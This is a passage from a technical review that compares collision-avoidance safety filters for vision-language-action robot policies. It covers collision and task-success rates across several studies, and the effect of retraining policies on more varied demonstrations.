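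That doesn't explain the 34.0%, which is also low in absolute terms. The test protocols differ, and Wilkinson and colleagues ran the controllers at 100 Hz, slightly changed the success criteria and supplied the obstacle's true name. Each figure also comes from 400 episodes across only eight scenarios, so an 8-point change could be partly due to chance. But Park and colleagues' KNOWS also lowered success on Long while raising it on Object and Goal, so the difference between short and long tasks is probably real.

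Long tasks chain two subtasks, so a small loss on each becomes a larger loss on the whole task. If the subtasks are equally hard and independent, a 54.3% success rate on the whole task implies 74% on each subtask. A drop to 68% on each is enough to lower the overall rate to 46.3%.

### A paired comparison of four systems

The most careful comparison of different filters is Agarwal's. He ran π0.5 without a filter, with AEGIS, with OSCBF and with his complete shield, including its optical-flow tracker. All four used the same episodes and the same sampling seed. The moving-obstacle figures are averages over six conditions with 624 episodes each, one of which has a stationary obstacle for reference. The safe-failure rates follow from the other rates:

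| Measure | No filter | AEGIS | OSCBF | Multi-link shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static: collisions | 83.44% | 30.75% | 66.88% | 27.00% |
| Static: task success | 60.00% | 64.88% | 60.56% | 60.31% |
| Static: safe success | 15.06% | 49.75% | 27.88% | 51.69% |
| Static: safe failures | 1.50% | 19.50% | 5.24% | 21.31% |
| Moving: collisions | 65.62% | 35.74% | 48.96% | 27.27% |
| Moving: task success | 62.93% | 62.55% | 65.17% | 61.38% |
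| Moving: safe success | 29.35% | 44.90% | 41.88% | 50.43% |
| Moving: safe failures | 5.03% | 19.36% | 9.16% | 22.30% |

Episodes from the same scene tend to have similar outcomes, so Agarwal doesn't treat them as independent. He averages the difference between two systems within each scene, then runs a permutation test. In this test, he randomly swaps the two systems' labels scene by scene and checks how often a difference as large as the real one appears. The moving conditions together contain only 17 scenes, so differences of a few points are hard to confirm.

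With moving obstacles, the shield had significantly fewer collisions than AEGIS, but its safe success was not significantly higher. Its task success was not significantly different from the unfiltered policy's, but filtering may still have lowered it by several points. Agarwal had decided beforehand to call two systems equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval of their difference stayed within 3 points, and the shield and the unfiltered policy did not meet that criterion.

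The shield's advantage grows when only episodes with recorded contact between robot and obstacle count as collisions. With moving obstacles, the collision rates are then 53.85% without a filter, 31.86% for OSCBF, 23.61% for AEGIS and 13.17% for the shield. The ranking is unchanged, but AEGIS's rate is now 1.8 times the shield's, up from 1.3 times. In the static tests, the remaining disturbances under multi-link coverage were also smaller, with a median of 32.5 mm compared with 148 mm for the unfiltered policy.

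OSCBF's rank is weak evidence about torque filtering because its spheres stop short of the open fingertips. If they end 3 cm short, for example, the filter detects no violation until the fingertips are 3 cm inside the obstacle's ellipsoid. A larger obstacle shape can compensate. If a bottle's ellipsoid extends 10 cm from centre to top but only 4 cm to the side, a sphere around it adds 6 cm at the side. In the condition where Agarwal tried bounding spheres, they brought OSCBF's collision rate close to the shield's, and its task success and safe success didn't differ significantly from the shield's. He also didn't tune OSCBF's published shapes and gains.

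OSCBF has the highest task success with moving obstacles and by far the fewest safe failures of the three filters. This is probably because it seldom stops the arm from hitting things, so it also seldom diverts the arm from its task.

The real SO-101 arm completed 11 of 16 placements with the shield and 13 of 16 without it, but these are too few trials to tell whether the shield lowered the success rate.

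### What stronger protection does to success

With VLPSA, Wilkinson and colleagues' full-arm filter, the robot collided in about a third as many episodes as with AEGIS, but task success was 55.5%, compared with 68.1% for AEGIS. Safe success was almost the same, at 52.1% with VLPSA and 54.4% with AEGIS. The extra protection reduced unsafe successes from 13.7% to 3.4% of episodes but more than doubled safe failures, from 18.6% to 39.1%.

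In the Object suite, VLPSA lowered task success from the unfiltered policy's 49.5% to 39.0%, but raised safe success from 20.8% to 38.2%. Some of the failures began when the filter diverted the arm and the policy then targeted the wrong object, which the filter blocked the arm from touching. The filter could not correct the policy's choice of target.

Protecting more objects can also reduce safe success. Zhen and colleagues compared two filters with the same ellipsoid around the gripper. One guarded only the designated obstacle, and the other guarded every object the task didn't involve. Guarding the additional objects raised the share of episodes without a disturbed object from 72.94% to 82.75%, but safe success fell from 55.56% to 46.25%. In the Goal suite, even the share of episodes without a disturbed object fell, from 86.25% to 77.25%.

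The complete filter, WBAG, did better on both measures, with 97.38% and 59.38%. It guards all the moving links and any held object, and replaces the ellipsoids with smooth distance functions fitted to each object's convex outline. Leaving out the held object lowered safe success to 46.31%. So wider coverage doesn't have to reduce success if the shapes fit well. These tests gave the filter the true identities of the target and other task objects, which a real robot would have to work out.

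### Out-of-distribution states after a correction

A policy trained on demonstrations is reliable only in states similar to those it has seen. Suppose that in every demonstration the arm carries a sponge to a basket at a height of 10 cm above the table, and the filter lifts the gripper to 25 cm to clear a box. The wrist camera then shows the table from a height absent from the training data. The policy's next action chunk may lead somewhere unrelated to the task, or it may lead back towards the box, in which case the filter pushes the gripper away again. Each further chunk starts from an unfamiliar state, and the filter does nothing to return the arm to a familiar one.

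This differs from the standstill in front of a wide obstacle, where the arm is blocked but the images can be entirely familiar. Both are safe failures, so engineers can't distinguish them by success and collision rates, yet they need different fixes. A better route planner would help with a standstill, but not if the policy can no longer choose suitable actions after the detour.

Hu and colleagues observed such states with AEGIS, and Römer and colleagues plotted them, as described earlier. A stronger test would change the training data and keep the filter. If unfamiliar states cause the failures, a policy trained on data covering more of the workspace should fail less often with the same filter.

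### Demonstrations that prepare a policy for corrections

*Intervention-Robust VLA* makes this test. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of states in ordinary demonstrations, $p_{\mathbb{S}}$ the distribution of states the robot visits when a filter is active, and $p_\nu$ the distribution in additional, more varied demonstrations. If a fraction $\beta$ of the training data is varied, the distance between the training data and the filtered states satisfies

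$$\mathrm{TV}(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\mathbb{S}}) \;\le\; (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_0, p_{\mathbb{S}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{TV}(p_\nu, p_{\mathbb{S}}),$$

where TV is the total variation distance, here the integral of the absolute difference between two distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that don't overlap. In the experiments $\beta$ is 0.75. If the two distances on the right were 1.6 and 1.0, the distance on the left would be at most 1.15.

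The theorem is less convincing than the experiments because it assumes that the varied demonstrations are nearer to the filtered states, which is close to what it concludes. It also treats $p_{\mathbb{S}}$ as fixed, although retraining changes the policy and therefore the states it visits.

They are the sponge and drawer tests from the section on policies with several plans, in which the versions of each policy differ only in 150 of their 200 demonstrations. Adding the two tasks together and including the unfiltered policy gives these numbers of successes in 40 trials:

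| Further demonstrations | Filter | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct motions | off | 15 | 21 |
| Direct motions | on | 2 | 16 |
| Varied paths, no obstacle in the way | on | 28 | 29 |
| Ways around an obstacle | on | 33 | 33 |

Every trial without the filter involved a collision, so none of π0.5's 15 successes or GR00T N1.5's 21 was safe. All successes with the filter were safe. With the filter, π0.5 almost never completed the tasks when it had learned only direct motions, but after training on varied demonstrations it succeeded more often than it had without the filter. GR00T N1.5's drop from 21 successes to 16 with the filter could be due to chance.

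The improvement also held for obstacles with new sizes, shapes and positions, where both kinds of varied demonstrations beat direct ones by at least 20 points. With two obstacles in the way, or an unfamiliar gooseneck-shaped one, π0.5 still reached at least 55% after varied demonstrations, compared with 0% and 5% after direct ones. Each figure comes from 20 trials, but the differences are large and consistent.

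### Retraining or leaving the policy unchanged

A filter's main attraction is that an engineer can add it to a finished policy. Retraining requires access to the weights and new demonstrations, and it has to be repeated whenever the developer releases a new model. AEGIS's results on short tasks suggest that retraining isn't always necessary.

However, many users already fine-tune a VLA model for their own robot, and varying the path in the demonstrations they planned to record takes little extra work. With 50 further demonstrations instead of 150, the two kinds of varied data still gave 60% and 50% safe success on the sponge task, compared with 5% for direct motions. Some of the benefit carries over between tasks. Training on 100 sponge demonstrations showing ways around an obstacle and 100 direct drawer demonstrations gave 65% on the drawer task, compared with 5% when all the demonstrations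 were direct.

Retraining can't replace the filter, since the retrained policies still collided in 50% to 65% of trials with unfamiliar obstacles when they ran without it. Cui and colleagues' LIBERO-Safety results also suggest that adding collision-free training data has diminishing returns. In the hardest tests of avoiding a hand holding an object, giving π0.5 ten times as many demonstrations per task reduced collisions only from 12.7% to 10.0% and raised success from 48.9% to 51.3%.

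The same results show that these policies have difficulty getting around obstacles even without a filter, so filters don't cause every safe failure. About 39% of the episodes in that test ended with neither success nor a collision, as the robots stopped too cautiously, moved back and forth or ran out of time. A motion planner with exact knowledge of the scene succeeded in 87% of episodes and never collided, so most of the tasks were feasible.

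PACS is another way to avoid retraining an existing policy when people come and go around the robot. It slows the robot along its planned path, which left task success almost unchanged in Römer and colleagues' tests.

### Why the results conflict

Barrier filters raised success by about 10 points in one study and nearly abolished it in another:

| Test | Obstacle | Policy and demonstrations | Success, no filter | Success, barrier filter |
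|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLIBERO (Hu and colleagues) | stationary object | π0.5, LIBERO data | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Simulated tasks (Römer and colleagues) | ball moving across the table | diffusion policy, 200 per task | 70% | 4% |
| Sorting on a real arm (Römer and colleagues) | person reaching for blocks | diffusion policy, 50 | 77% | 43% |
| Sponge and drawer (*Intervention-Robust VLA*) | stationary object, always on the direct path | π0.5, 200 direct per task | 38% | 5% |
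| Sponge and drawer (*Intervention-Robust VLA*) | as above | GR00T N1.5, 200 direct per task | 53% | 40% |

One reason is that filters have more room to improve task success in some tests than in others. In Agarwal's static tests, the unfiltered policy failed in 46% of episodes with a collision and 9% of those without one. Harder scenes probably cause both collisions and failures, but preventing collisions should still turn many failures into successes. In Römer and colleagues' simulation, the ball did little to disturb the tasks. The unfiltered policy succeeded in 91% of runs with its usual controller, so a filter could add at most 9 percentage points.

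The controller explains part of the gap too. Switching to joint control lowered task success from 91% to 70% before any filtering. The barrier filter also used joint control, so 70% is the fairer baseline for its 4%. AEGIS corrects the gripper commands directly.

The obstacle's motion matters as well, and here Agarwal's paired tests are useful because they keep the policy and the filters the same. Task success in the six conditions was:

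| Obstacle | No filter | AEGIS | Multi-link shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 53.53% | 62.98% | 60.26% |
| Circles with a 25 mm radius | 66.03% | 74.68% | 66.83% |
| Moves 50 mm away | 56.41% | 58.17% | 55.29% |
| Moves 150 mm away | 65.38% | 53.69% | 58.49% |
| Moves 300 mm away | 67.63% | 62.66% | 64.58% |
| Moves back and forth over 300 mm | 68.59% | 63.14% | 62.82% |

AEGIS raised success by about 9 points when the obstacle stayed roughly in place, but lowered it by 5 to 12 points when the obstacle moved 150 mm or more. An obstacle that moves away interferes less with the unfiltered policy, while AEGIS keeps avoiding the obstacle's original position. The shield follows the obstacle but still lowered success by 3 to 7 points in those conditions. Each row covers only 13 scenes, and the circling-obstacle test used a partly different set, so the pattern is more reliable than any single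 figure.

A ball or a hand that keeps returning to the work area is even harder to handle. There may be no lasting way around it, and a barrier filter pushes the arm away each time the ball or hand approaches.

None of this explains the result for π0.5 in the last test, where the obstacle was stationary and collisions were common. The results with varied demonstrations showed that the training data made the difference there. The choice of policy matters too, because GR00T N1.5 lost much less task success with the same demonstrations, obstacles and filter. The LIBERO version of π0.5 may lose less on SafeLIBERO because it learned many tasks in similar scenes and because the detours there are often shorter, but nobody has tested this.

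The missing experiment is to run AEGIS on the moving-ball tasks and PACS on SafeLIBERO, which would show how much of the conflict comes from the filters and how much from the tests.

### The cost when nothing is in the way

A robot's path is presumably clear for most of its working hours. A filter by definition passes safe commands unchanged, so in principle it should not reduce task success when the path is clear. In practice, it can react to an obstacle that isn't there or isn't in the way.

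Römer and colleagues found that success was 93% with and without the PACS filter when nobody was nearby. Bolla tested a filter that used an exact simulator, on LIBERO scenes with no added obstacles. The filter departed from π0.5's first choice in only 3.6% of decisions on LIBERO-Spatial and 4.9% on LIBERO-10, but success on LIBERO-10 still fell by 5 points. Those scenes still had hazards, since the filter also guarded against pushing other objects, pressing too hard and tilting what the robot carried.

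It is still unknown how much barrier filters reduce task success in ordinary scenes, because the studies of AEGIS, KNOWS, the multi-link shield, VLPSA and WBAG all use SafeLIBERO, which adds an obstacle to every scene. AEGIS could well reduce task success in scenes without one, because its prompt tells the vision-language model to identify the single most critical obstacle and allows only an object's name as the answer. If there were no obstacle, the model would presumably still name an object, possibly one the robot needs.

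Agarwal's tests give an idea of how much a phantom obstacle lowers task success. When the real obstacle moved 300 mm away and the multi-link shield kept avoiding its old position, task success was 58.81%, compared with 67.63% without a filter. When the shield received the obstacle's true motion, success was 68.59%. The two shielded versions also used different descriptions to detect the obstacle, so the 10-point gap between them isn't due to the position alone.

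Cui and colleagues tried the equivalent with π0.5, trained to avoid obstacles. When they removed the obstacles, the policy moved straight to the target instead of repeating the detours from its demonstrations. They show this with example paths, not success rates.

Properly measuring how much barrier filters reduce task success would take little effort. It would only require running the original LIBERO scenes with the filter on and off, using the same random seeds, and counting the successes that become failures when the filter is on.
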